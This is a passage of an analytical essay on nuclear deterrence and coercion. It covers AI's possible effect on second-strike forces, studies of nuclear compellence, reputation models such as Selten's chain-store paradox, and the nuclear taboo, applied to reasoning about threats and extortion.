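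Missile defence is also very difficult. Winter-Levy mentions an American plan that might cost about $3.5 trillion over twenty years and could perhaps stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an attack on the scale Russia could launch. This estimate is consistent with Pimpale's argument that such costs will fall, but it shows how far they have to fall.

An attacker could not rehearse the whole operation. Suppose advisers told the president that an attack had a 95% chance of success against each of four targets: silos, submarines, mobile launchers and the command system. If these chances were independent, the chance that all four attacks succeeded would be 0.95^4, or about 81%. The president would have to accept a 19% chance of devastating retaliation while relying on a system that nobody had tried in war. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to locate all of China's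 nuclear weapons.

Their confidence depends on the defender having time to respond. If AI improves faster than governments can adapt, defenders could face temporary *windows of vulnerability*. A country's rivals would have years of warning if it covered the ocean with sensors, but they might have none if it used AI to learn more from satellite images and intercepted signals it already had. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very rapid leap in AI could change their conclusion, though they expect politics and military bureaucracy to slow its use.

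Deterrence could become more dangerous even if it survives, because a government that fears losing its weapons to a first strike may build more of them, let junior commanders launch them or cut back communication to avoid interception. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) are unsure whether even AI that outperformed humans at most work could disarm a nuclear power, partly because the weapons are simple and not connected to networks. But they warn that frightened governments might build systems that launch automatically unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. The threat of retaliation would then survive a disarming strike, but a missed cancellation could start a war.

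Horowitz argues that the same uses of AI could help or harm. An AI system that recognised missile launches sooner would give leaders more time to think. But developers would have to train it largely on simulated attacks, since there are almost no real ones, and officers who trusted it too much might not question a false alarm the way Petrov did. Unmanned submarines could stay at sea longer, making retaliation more certain, but would have nobody aboard to notice a mistake. Better tracking of mobile launchers would help an attacker only if its weapons could arrive before the launchers moved.

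He expects the danger to be greatest early on, when people trust AI more than it deserves. Later they may trust it too little and ignore good warnings, until experience teaches them what to expect from it. He also thinks that governments confident in their second strike will be less tempted to take risks with AI, while North Korea and Pakistan might be more tempted because they consider their forces vulnerable. If he is right, better tracking could do harm by pushing the most worried governments to automate, even when it falls far short of making a disarming strike possible.

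### Safe weapons and accidental war

Schelling argued in the 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that a country whose forces can survive an attack is better able to deal with false alarms and accidents. Its leaders can wait to find out whether a warning is real, which reduces the danger from false alarms, but they can still retaliate by mistake after waiting.

Wohlstetter acknowledged that some measures that protect weapons, such as keeping forces on alert, dispersing them and moving them around, also make accidents more likely. He used American bombers to show how much procedures matter. If 500 bombers took off on a false alarm with orders to attack unless recalled, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the recall, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would fly on. The Air Force instead told crews to turn back unless they received an order to continue, so a bomber whose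 radio failed would return home. Missiles can't be launched before the final decision to attack in this way, because nobody can reliably call them back.

Hiding protects submarines but makes it harder to tell a crew that no war has started, as it did with B-59. Having many warheads also protects a force but raises the risk of a mistaken launch. An attacker has to destroy all 400 warheads in the earlier example to escape retaliation, but one mistaken launch is enough to carry out the threat. If each warhead had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance a year of such a launch, the risk for the whole force would be about 0.4% a year. The chance of going a thousand years without one would be about 2%, even if no enemy ever had a reason to attack.

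## Threats to prevent and threats to extract

The argument from precedent depends on how often nuclear-armed rivals have wanted to attack each other, which nobody knows. A threat may never be carried out because fear stopped the target from doing the forbidden thing, because the target did it anyway and the threatener backed down, or because the target never wanted to do it.

People who cite nuclear deterrence as a precedent usually mean that a threat of mass destruction can work for generations without being carried out. The threat works in this sense only if the target complies out of fear. It has failed if the threatener backs down, even though everyone escapes harm. If the target never wanted to act, the threat was never tested and made no difference.

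Leaving mistakes aside, the yearly risk that a threat is carried out is the product of three probabilities: that the target is tempted to defy the threat, that a tempted target does so, and that the threatener then follows through. With the invented numbers below, this risk is the same in three very different situations.

| Situation | Target is tempted | Tempted target goes ahead | Threatener carries out the threat | Yearly risk |
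|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear restrains the target | 10% | 1% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Threatener nearly always backs down | 10% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Target is hardly ever tempted | 0.1% | 100% | 50% | 0.05% |

All three explanations give a 96% chance of 81 years without an attack, so counting quiet years cannot distinguish them. If the target became tempted every year, the annual risk of an attack would rise to 0.5% if fear restrains the target, and to 50% if the target had simply had no reason to act. The risk would also be 0.5% if the threatener backs down, but the threat would prevent nothing.

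### Sorting the confrontations

The outcome in Berlin has more than one possible explanation, because each side was threatening the other. The Western powers threatened war if the Soviet Union seized West Berlin. It never seized the city, perhaps from fear and perhaps because it did not want it enough to fight any kind of war. Moscow demanded in 1958 and again in 1961 that Western forces leave. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, count both demands as nuclear threats. The Soviet Union backed the first with missiles stationed in East Germany and more than twenty nuclear tests, and the second with about fifty tests. The Western powers stayed, and Moscow backed down.

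In March 1969 the Soviet Union and China, both nuclear-armed, fought twice over their river border. Moscow wanted China to return to talks about the border. In June Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, and in August Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to a real attack. China then agreed to talk, so Downes and Glaser count the August threat as a success. Perkovich (2026) writes in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* that the analyst Michael Gerson found no evidence that Moscow ever seriously considered a nuclear strike. If Gerson is right, China gave in to a bluff, a few months after both countries' nuclear weapons had failed to prevent the fighting.

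Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973 to recover land they had lost in 1967. Israel probably had nuclear weapons by then but had never said so. Deterrence failed if the weapons were meant to prevent any attack. If they were meant to prevent the destruction of Israel, they may have led Egypt and Syria to limit their aims, though the two countries may never have hoped for more. During the same war, the United States raised its alert level to keep Soviet troops out of Egypt. They stayed out, but Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, later said that Washington had never come close to nuclear war.

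When Argentina seized the Falklands in 1982 and refused to leave, Britain retook the islands with conventional forces. The war is evidence that a nuclear state will sometimes fight without using its nuclear weapons, but it is hardly an example of a threat that was not carried out, since Britain had stated no nuclear threat.

In the Kargil war of 1999, India had stronger conventional forces than Pakistan but did not send them across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) describe two explanations in *No paradox here*. V. P. Malik, India's army chief at the time, said the country's leaders wanted international support. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly infers that they mainly feared Pakistan's nuclear weapons, though he acknowledges that no clear public statement proves it. Bailo and Goldsmith see no way to settle the question with the available evidence.

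The broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich considers only one serious, made in September 2022 as Ukrainian forces were driving the Russians back. President Putin said that he would use every available weapon to defend Russian territory and that he was not bluffing. American intelligence officers told President Biden that the chance of nuclear use was up to 50% if Russian lines collapsed and Moscow risked losing Crimea. Ukraine never came close to retaking Crimea, so nobody knows what Putin would have done. Western governments kept arming Ukraine despite the vaguer warnings. They avoided fighting Russia themselves, though few had wanted to.

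After India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, President Trump said that the United States had "stopped a nuclear conflict". Perkovich cites Indian and Pakistani analysts who concluded that neither side had made a nuclear threat or thought that the other had.

It is therefore plausible that states complied out of fear over Berlin, in late 1969 and perhaps at Kargil, but nobody can prove it. Several of the other cases involved no clear threat, and including them makes the list of unexecuted threats look longer than it is. Specialists disagree even about how many nuclear threats the United States has made. McGeorge Bundy, whom Perkovich cites, believed that it made none from 1962 to 1984. The political scientist Richard Betts, who counts any official suggestion that nuclear weapons might be used, found several American threats, including ones in 1973 and 1980.

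### Peace without the bomb

In 1988 the political scientist John Mueller argued that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the long peace between the great powers. Both superpowers had already learned from the Second World War how destructive a major war is. Each had emerged with much of what it wanted, and Soviet doctrine favoured revolution abroad over direct attack. Mueller compared the extra fear that nuclear weapons cause to the difference between jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and a fifth-floor one. The higher jump is worse to think about, but people who are reasonably content with life won't jump from either window.

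The memory of a terrible war has not always prevented another, since Europe was at war again 21 years after 1918. Soviet leaders also wanted changes in Berlin and Cuba and took risks to get them. Mueller could answer that even without nuclear weapons, fear of another world war would have stopped both sides at the same point. We cannot show from the Cold War alone that he is wrong, because nobody can rerun it without the weapons.

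If he is right, the superpowers' peace belongs in the last row of the table, with the targets that are hardly ever tempted. It would then be no reason to expect peace between parties that would gain a great deal from attacking or exploiting each other.

### Whether nuclear pairs fight less

Some researchers have tried to solve this problem by comparing many pairs of states. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, studied every pair in the international system and found that war was much less likely when both states had nuclear weapons and more likely when only one did. Pairs in which both had them also took more risks in smaller disputes, which he saw as support for the stability-instability paradox.

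Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reanalyzed his data. His estimates had implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than two non-nuclear states. In an earlier blog post, Bell and Miller (2013) attributed the size of this effect to a computational error. Using methods they consider better, they found that two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars. They also found that such states were not significantly more likely to fight at low levels, after accounting for how often they had fought before both had the weapons.

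Nuclear pairs may still be less likely to go to war even if the difference is not statistically significant. The data that Bailo and Goldsmith use, which run from 1954 to 2010, include only 1,115 years of observation for all 44 nuclear pairs combined, against 513,622 for pairs without nuclear weapons. If an ordinary pair of states fought one war every 10,000 years and nuclear weapons made no difference, the nuclear pairs would have fought 0.11 wars on average, with an 89% chance of fighting none.

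Ordinary pairs of countries are a poor comparison, since most are like Tanzania and Turkey, which have little to fight about. The five most quarrelsome nuclear pairs, such as India and Pakistan, together provide 193 years of data. If rivals like these would fight once a century without nuclear weapons, we should expect about two wars in that time. Only one conflict, at Kargil, reached the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. But even if the weapons had no effect, there would be a 43% chance of one war or none. There are too few data to confirm or rule out a strong deterrent effect.

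To make a fairer comparison, Bailo and Goldsmith combined other pairs of states into a composite for each nuclear pair, matched to that pair's history before it had nuclear weapons. They then compared the real pair with its composite in the period after that. They tested India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. Only one of the three pairs fitted the prediction that nuclear rivals fight more at the conventional level.

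Other researchers do find support for the paradox. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) presents a formal model in which conventional war becomes much less likely if either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) think earlier results were mixed because researchers overlooked indirect conflict, which they find significantly more common between nuclear states. In *Nuclear weapons as shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states were slower to turn to violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises happened.

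That last result is probably the best statistical evidence that nuclear weapons restrain people who are already in a confrontation, which is where the effect of fear has to be tested. But it still concerns protecting what a state already has.

### Why demands are harder to back with threats

Researchers have studied compellence much less than deterrence. A search described in *Militarized Compellent Threats* found 152 security studies articles from 1960 to 2006 with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title, and four with "compellence" or "compellent".

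A deterrent threat leaves the next move to the target. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018) retells Schelling's example of a driver who parks in another car's path, so that any collision is the other driver's decision. If the parked driver instead wants the other car to move, he has to start driving towards it and convince the other driver that he won't brake. He can bluff much more easily while parked, because he doesn't need to show that he is willing to crash.

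Compellent threats often require the threatener to inflict some harm and then increase it until the target gives in. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to this because even a small first strike might start a general war. The threatener must also convince the target that complying will stop the harm. When the Soviet prime minister flew to Beijing in September 1969 to open talks, Chinese leaders suspected that the offer was cover for an invasion.

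A target may also fear that giving in will bring more demands. In the earlier example, a state that valued a disputed territory at 1 and would lose 100 in a war held back if the risk of war was above 1%. Suppose instead that a threatener demands something worth 1, and that each concession has a 90% chance of leading to another demand of the same size. A target that gives in each time loses 10 on average, so if one refusal would end the demands, it should refuse unless the risk of war is above 10%.

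The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann give further reasons specific to nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons can destroy a city but cannot occupy it, rescue hostages or find a fugitive. Using them to enforce a demand would bring sanctions, isolation and new alliances against the attacker. A state that makes demands is rarely fighting for its survival, so it has little reason to accept these consequences. A state defending its existence has much more reason to accept them, so its threats are easier to believe.

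### Two answers about nuclear coercion

In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) tested whether nuclear weapons help states extract concessions. They examined 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001, in each of which a state demanded a change and threatened force if it did not get it. Some threats came from several states together, so there were 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force.

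| | Nuclear challengers | Non-nuclear challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% |
| Estimated success with other factors held constant | 29% | 41% |
| The same estimate for non-nuclear targets only | 24% | 40% |
| Challengers that made a show of force | 78% | 74% |
| Demands about territory or leadership | 51% | 72% |

With other factors held constant, the gap between 29% and 41% is small enough to be chance, so Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude that nuclear weapons do not help, but not that they hurt. The result did not change when they counted warheads, left out the years before 1945 or accepted partial concessions as success. Nuclear states also do not seem to fail because they choose harder disputes, since fewer of their demands concern territory or leadership. For instance, the United States could not make Iran release the American embassy hostages in 1979, although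 Iran would have given up little by releasing them.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and reached a different conclusion. In his sample of 52 pairs of states in 20 crises, the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. He argues that this state would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a higher risk of one. In the terms used earlier, a state with a stake of 1 will tolerate a 1% risk of war if it would lose 100 and a 2% risk if it would lose 50. If neither side can tell exactly how much risk the other will tolerate, the side with the higher limit should win more often.

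The two studies differ partly because they count different things. Kroenig took his cases from a general collection of international crises, and Sechser and Fuhrmann cite an analysis that found no coercive threat in about 85% of the collection's entries. The collection lists the 1964 rescue of hostages from the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat because Moscow had denounced the operation, even though Washington had demanded nothing from Moscow. It also doesn't distinguish between getting something by threat and taking it by force. The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, for example, won by force after Iraq had rejected its ultimatum.

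On the blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig (2013) replied that Sechser and Fuhrmann's data must be faulty, because the few significant results in their appendix imply that weaker states are better at coercion. But the data could be sound if weak states threaten only when they are likely to succeed and strong states ask for more. A strong state that demands ten villages and gets them a quarter of the time gains an average of 2.5 villages per threat, while a weak state that demands two and gets them half the time gains only one. If this is what happens, success rates alone are not enough to show that nuclear weapons give no leverage.

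Both results depend on how researchers classify a small number of cases. Higgins and colleagues found in *Survivability Not Superiority* that Kroenig's result disappears under other reasonable coding choices and statistical models. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, Kyle Beardsley questions how Sechser and Fuhrmann decide which state is the challenger, using the Cuban missile crisis as an example. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that such findings conflict because different crises work in different ways, so the answer depends on which cases researchers select.

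Downes and Glaser object, more basically, that neither collection contains many nuclear threats. They count a case as a nuclear threat only if a state demands a change and threatens, openly or by its actions, to use a nuclear weapon. Only 12% of nuclear states' threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data and 17% of Kroenig's cases meet this test. Downes and Glaser find just ten such threats since 1945, of which three plausibly succeeded: the American warning to Japan after Hiroshima, the American demand over Cuba in 1962 and the second Soviet threat to China in 1969.

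They also explain why the size of an arsenal might matter less than Kroenig expects. A target that sees a nuclear threat coming can give way early, so the targets that remain in a crisis tend to be determined to resist. A large nuclear advantage should make success more likely only when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan.

### Whether failed extortion is reassuring

The historical evidence is therefore mostly about deterrence, while the worry Moorhouse and MacAskill raise is mostly about extortion. Deterrent threats have lasted for decades between several pairs of rivals. In contrast, there have been ten demands backed by nuclear threats in eighty years, and none lasted more than a few years.

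Even the three successes were not clearly extortion, because carrying out the threat could have helped the threatener directly. More atomic bombs would have weakened an enemy in a war already under way, and attacks on missile sites in Cuba or nuclear sites in China would have removed a danger. The Soviet threat to Britain and France during the Suez crisis of 1956 was closer to extortion, because Moscow had no other reason to fire rockets at London. Sechser and Fuhrmann list the threat as a success because the two countries withdrew from the canal. Downes and Glaser count it as a failure because they think the withdrawal very probably had other causes.

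If even nuclear weapons are poor tools of extortion, perhaps advanced civilizations would rarely attempt extortion and would rarely succeed when they did. This reason for comfort deserves some weight, because it addresses the resources lost to threats that work.

Failed extortion is harmless only if the threatener then backs down. Downes and Glaser count seven nuclear demands as failures, but in two of these the target did what the threatener wanted for other reasons. Targets defied the other five demands, and none of these cases led to a nuclear attack. With only five cases, the chance that a defied threat is carried out could still be as high as 45%, by the usual 95% standard. Laplace's rule gives a 14% chance for the next one. The warning to Japan is a worse precedent, because the United States bombed Nagasaki three days after making it.

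Nuclear states have also carried out many of their failed threats with non-nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of unsuccessful threats includes those that preceded the British and French attack on Egypt in 1956, China's invasion of Vietnam in 1979, and the wars that the United States and its allies fought over Kuwait, Kosovo and Afghanistan. When force was useful and they could bear the consequences, these states often did what they had threatened. Their restraint with nuclear weapons may therefore come more from the consequences they would face for using them than from any general habit of backing down.

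Successful extortion might also go unnoticed if frightened targets made concessions before anyone demanded them. Downes and Glaser doubt that this has happened with nuclear weapons. Concessions large enough to matter would be visible, and a target can usually wait to see whether a demand comes before giving in. Waiting would be less attractive to a target that expected no warning.

A low success rate would discourage extortion only if the extortionist stood to lose a lot from failure. If a threat succeeds 20% of the time, the rate for nuclear challengers in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, it is worth making when the gain from success is more than four times the loss from failure. Few demands meet that test for a government that risks sanctions, humiliation or war, but nearly all would for a party that could make threats easily and would lose almost nothing by either walking away from a refusal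 or carrying out the threat.

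## Reputation for carrying out threats and for restraint

A threatener who loses by carrying out a threat may still do it to build a reputation with others. A gang that burns down a shop because its owner refuses to pay protection money earns nothing from the fire, but neighbouring shopkeepers are then more likely to pay.

### The chain-store paradox

Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, showed that this motive is surprisingly hard to explain if everyone is rational. Imagine a chain with a shop in each of twenty towns. In one town after another, a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can either share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, give general payoffs for this game, of which these are one example:

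| What happens in a town | Rival's payoff | Chain's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Rival enters, chain shares | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rival enters, chain fights | −0.5 | −1 |

A price war costs the chain 1, and keeping out a rival is worth 2. If a war in the first town deterred the other nineteen rivals, the chain would end up with 37, compared with 0 if it shared every market.

But solving the game backwards removes the reason to fight. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market. It will do this whatever happened in the nineteenth town, so it would gain nothing from a price war there and shares that market too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so every rival enters and the chain never fights. Selten saw a "disturbing disagreement" between this result and how people would plausibly play, and thought that only a theory of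 limited rationality could explain it.

### A slight doubt

Kreps and Wilson found an explanation in which the players are rational. In their model, the rivals think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. Such a chain always fights, so a chain that shares the market even once proves that it is ordinary, and every later rival enters. An ordinary chain therefore has a reason to fight early rivals, so that later ones remain unsure which kind of chain it is.

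The doubt can be tiny. With the payoffs above, a rival enters only if it thinks the chance of a price war is 50% or less. A chain that enjoys price wars would certainly start one. Therefore, if the chain does fight, by Bayes's rule later rivals must at least double their estimate of the chance that it enjoys fighting. Starting from 1 in 1,000, ten doublings would take that estimate past 100%, so at most ten rivals, the last in the sequence, would ever risk entering. Earlier rivals stay out because they know that even an ordinary chain would fight to protect its reputation.

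The limit of ten, which is the same for twenty towns or ten thousand, assumes that every rival would rather stay out than face a certain price war. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) allows for rivals who would gain so much by entering that they accept a price war. The chain fights them too, because sharing the market with them would encourage others to enter. If 2% of rivals are like this, a chain will fight about twenty price wars against a thousand rivals and about two hundred against ten thousand.

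Milgrom and Roberts also found that a firm will pay more for a reputation if it expects to use it more often and cares more about later profits. An impatient firm may not try to build one. In Kreps and Wilson's version, with the payoffs above, an ordinary chain gives in to the first challenge if it values the next town's profits at less than a third of this town's.

Kreps and Wilson admit that such results depend heavily on what the players are unsure about. They suspect that a theorist could produce almost any behaviour in the game by choosing that uncertainty cleverly enough. Their solution shows that rational parties might carry out threats for the sake of reputation, but whether they would depends on what their audience already suspects about them.

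### When the target has a reputation too

Kreps and Wilson also studied a single rival that can challenge the chain repeatedly and might be the kind that prefers to enter even if the chain always fights. An ordinary rival then has a reason to imitate that kind, hoping the chain will give up. This leads to a war of attrition, in which each side keeps taking losses and hopes to outlast the other.

These fights can be long when much is at stake later. A player keeps fighting only if the chance that the other side is about to give in makes up for the loss from another round. When more encounters remain, outlasting the opponent wins more, so a smaller chance is enough. With the payoffs above and twenty encounters left, the rival gives in at a rate of 2.5% per encounter and the chain at 5%, and both rates rise as the end approaches. A fight under way has about a 35% chance of lasting through half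 of the remaining encounters.

A party that resolves never to give in to extortion faces the same problem. The policy protects the party once others believe the party will keep to it, but until then a threatener has a reason to keep doing harm to test its resolve.

### When execution pays

A simpler calculation gives the main idea. Let *c* be what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat, and *m* the number of later encounters. Let Δ*q* be the rise in each later target's chance of yielding, compared with what it would be if the threatener backed down, and let *g* be the gain from each concession. A threatener who cares only about these things carries out the threat when

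*c* < *m* × Δ*q* × *g*.

If *c* is 10, *m* is 20, Δ*q* is 0.4 and *g* is 5, the right-hand side is 40, so the threatener gains a net 30 by carrying out the threat. Each later encounter adds 2 to the value of the reputation, so six are enough to make carrying out the threat worthwhile. Gauthier's company relied on the same calculation when it fought unprofitable price wars because the policy was profitable over time.

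After an all-out nuclear war, *m* would be close to zero, because the target and probably the threatener would be in ruins and few governments would be left to draw any lesson. If *m* is zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever the values of Δ*q* and *g*, while *c* includes the threatener's own cities. The superpowers therefore lacked one of the strongest ordinary reasons for carrying out a threat, which is the effect on their reputation.

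Unlike in an all-out nuclear war, a state that destroyed one city in a country with no nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies would survive, and so would the other governments watching. No state has done this since 1945, and that is better evidence than the absence of all-out war that governments resist carrying out threats for the sake of reputation. But they have seldom had the occasion, since Downes and Glaser count only five nuclear demands of any kind that a target defied.

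### Whether states learn from each other's record

Δ*q* is the hardest part of the condition to measure, but governments often act as if it were large. President Truman justified fighting in Korea by arguing that doing nothing would invite aggression elsewhere. In 1965 an official memo attributed 70% of the case for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security. In 1975, after the United States had lost the war, Cambodia seized an American container ship, the *Mayaguez*, and the Ford administration responded aggressively, partly to show that America still had resolve.

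Daryl Press doubts that such displays achieve much. His doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, used American and British archives to find out how officials judged Soviet threats during the crises over Berlin and Cuba from 1958 to 1962. Moscow repeatedly made threats and backed down, yet its credibility grew. The officials predicted what Moscow would do from its power and what it had at stake, rather than from its record of bluffing. *The Credibility of Power* (Press 2004) found that German leaders in the 1930s believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured those countries and dismissed them once it had shifted.

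In *Reputation and international politics*, the political scientist Jonathan Mercer used crises before the First World War to test deterrence theory against ideas from social psychology, and similarly concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. He argues that when an adversary backs down, leaders attribute it to the circumstances and expect a different response next time, but they are more likely to attribute standing firm to the adversary's character. If he is right, backing down does a threatener little harm, but carrying out a threat could still make later adversaries more afraid.

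Leaders may also overestimate how closely others watch them. Appel (2013), in *America’s Reputation Isn’t On The Line*, quotes Mercer's example of Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, who was certain in 1950 that the Korean War had put America's credibility at stake. Mercer thinks such worries were often mistaken. The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”* quotes Press's observation that leaders who ignore their enemies' past actions still assume their enemies will study theirs. A threatener acts on the Δ*q* it believes in, so a government could do great harm to protect a reputation that nobody else was paying attention to.

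Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, argue that the sceptics missed the effect of reputation by studying decisions made during crises. By then, leaders have already taken the other side's record into account, so they concentrate on new information, such as troop movements. The record should therefore have most effect earlier, when a government is deciding whether to start a dispute. For example, before Argentina invaded the Falklands, its foreign minister noted that Britain had preferred to make deals over Suez and Rhodesia, and inferred that Britain would not fight for the islands.

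To test the idea, they used 2,332 military disputes between 1816 and 2001, including threats and shows of force as well as fighting. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and reduced the effect to zero over ten years. They looked at how often other countries started disputes with it.

A country that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. Part of this difference arises because some countries are involved in more disputes, but after allowing for that, the risk was still more than twice as high. Governments that had taken no part in the original dispute also seemed to draw lessons from it, since their challenges rose by about 60%. Replacing the leader who had yielded did not restore the country's reputation. A country with no military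 victory in the past ten years was 50% more likely to face a challenge than one that had fought and won the year before.

The effect was strongest when the new dispute resembled the old one. Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely. Yielding over other matters had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, and that effect could have been due to chance.

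A country that is losing its strength or its will to fight might yield one year and attract a challenge the next, even if nobody remembered the first dispute. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo account for military capabilities, and their result holds when they compare each pair of countries only with itself over time, but neither step completely rules out this explanation. *The Credibility Myth Revisited* objects that their study does not measure reputation at all. Its author nevertheless accepts in War on the Rocks that a state's past behaviour probably influences its adversaries, which is enough for the reputational motive.

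Even so, a large percentage increase can matter little if challenges are rare. Suppose that each potential challenger would normally start a dispute with a country once a century, and that each dispute does the country 5 units of harm. A 60% increase that fades over ten years adds about 3.3 percentage points to the total chance of a dispute with each challenger. Avoiding that increase prevents about 0.17 units of expected harm per challenger, so the country would need about sixty potential challengers, more than most countries have, to justify a fight that does it 10 units of harm.

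Reputation between states seems to be real, but it is seldom worth a very damaging fight. Press's Soviet case is the closest to the nuclear precedent. It is mildly reassuring, because the Soviet government had powerful forces and backed down repeatedly, yet its adversaries kept taking its threats seriously.

### A reputation for restraint

Reputation can also be a reason to hold back. In 1999 the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that deterrence alone did not explain why nobody had used nuclear weapons since Nagasaki. As CISAC's *Russia’s invasion of Ukraine has eroded the nuclear taboo* explains, she also credited a *nuclear taboo*, a widely shared belief that using them is unacceptable. T. V. Paul prefers the term *tradition of non-use*. In his 2009 book of that name, he argues that states hold back partly because a nuclear attack would damage their reputation and set a dangerous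 precedent.

A leader who felt bound by a taboo would not consider a nuclear attack, however useful, while one who followed a tradition would weigh the benefits against the damage to the country's reputation and might go ahead. In the earlier example, a threatener gained 30 by carrying out its threat as an example to others. If doing so also made twenty future partners each 30 percentage points less likely to agree to a trade worth 10, the threatener would lose an expected 60 and would do better to back down. The same audience can therefore respond to a threat being carried out by giving in to later threats or by refusing to deal with the threatener.

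The best evidence for some kind of restraint comes from wars against opponents who could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, although North Vietnam had none. Fear of retaliation by North Vietnam's Soviet and Chinese allies might explain part of that restraint.

Survey experiments suggest that the public would offer little resistance to nuclear use. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans whether they would support nuclear strikes in hypothetical situations. Support rose dramatically when nuclear weapons were better than conventional ones at destroying an important target. People who opposed using them seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that could lead other states to attack America or its allies. This fear is closer to Paul's tradition of non-use than to a taboo, and it would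 do little to prevent nuclear use if people came to think that other states would not follow the example.

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked survey respondents about a hypothetical war that Iran had started and that had already killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president could invade, which would likely kill another 20,000 Americans, or try to end the war from the air. About 60% of respondents approved of a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. According to The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan told an audience that approval was still almost 60% when the attack would kill two million civilians. He concluded that public support for sparing civilians is "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war", according to Stanford News (2017).

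Offering an alternative to war made some difference. In another version of the survey, respondents could choose a deal that let Iran's supreme leader stay on as a spiritual leader, without political power and safe from prosecution. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, in War on the Rocks, reports that 41.1% preferred the deal and 40.3% preferred the nuclear strike.

A state that used nuclear weapons might also face less condemnation abroad than its leaders expect. In 1950 the American policy paper NSC-68 predicted that people in other countries would be more likely than Americans to doubt the justice of an American nuclear war. Schwartz (2024) tested this kind of claim with experiments in the United States and India. He reports in Lawfare that respondents were no less supportive of a nuclear attack by an allied or partner country than of one by their own, and that between 37%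 and 54% supported attacks by foreign countries. None of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, so the results are little evidence of attitudes to a war in which the other side could retaliate.

Survey answers are also weak evidence of what a president would do, because respondents do not have to give the order or live with the result. But the experiments make it hard to credit public opinion with most of the restraint since 1945. Leaders probably held back because they had scruples, feared the consequences or had no pressing military need. Some specialists think Russia's threats over Ukraine have weakened the norm against using nuclear weapons, while World Politics Review's *The War in Ukraine May Actually Be Strengthening the Nuclear Taboo* suggests the reverse.

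### Many players and smaller threats

The reputational motive is strongest where there are many players, the threats are small compared with the threatener's resources, and everyone who matters survives to see what happens. For example, according to Milgrom and Roberts, government investigators in the United States and Britain early in the twentieth century found many cases in which shipping lines used "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors. A line that lost money on a few voyages was still in business afterwards, and so were other potential competitors.

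Governments that face several separatist movements are in a similar position. Those that make concessions to one group are more likely to face further challenges than those that refuse, so a government may fight the first group over a region that would not by itself justify a war.

If Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her, she has a much stronger motive to carry out the threat when she could make the same threat to five hundred others who care about animals. If she would lose 10 by carrying it out and gain 5 from each later concession, making each of the others just one percentage point more likely to give in would bring an expected gain of 500 × 0.01 × 5 = 25, more than her loss. The superpowers had no comparable motive, because carrying out their largest threats would have destroyed both the threatener and most of the audience.

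The others could take away Alice's motive by refusing to trade with anyone who carries out such threats, or by making it clear that none of them will ever give in to one. If she were sure they would refuse, Δ*q* would be zero and hurting the animals would gain her nothing. If she were unsure, she would have a reason to test them, and in Kreps and Wilson's war of attrition the testing can last a long time before either side gives in.

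## Who bears the cost when a threat is carried out

Carrying out a nuclear threat would have ruined either superpower, whereas Alice would lose only a little money by carrying out her threat to mistreat animals. If advanced civilizations could also carry out threats with little harm to themselves, one of the main conditions behind the nuclear peace would be missing, and the argument's fourth premise would be harder to defend.

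### A ruinous threat and a cheap one

Suppose a nuclear-armed state demands a territory that it and its rival each value at 10. If the rival refuses and the state attacks, the rival retaliates and both lose 1,000.

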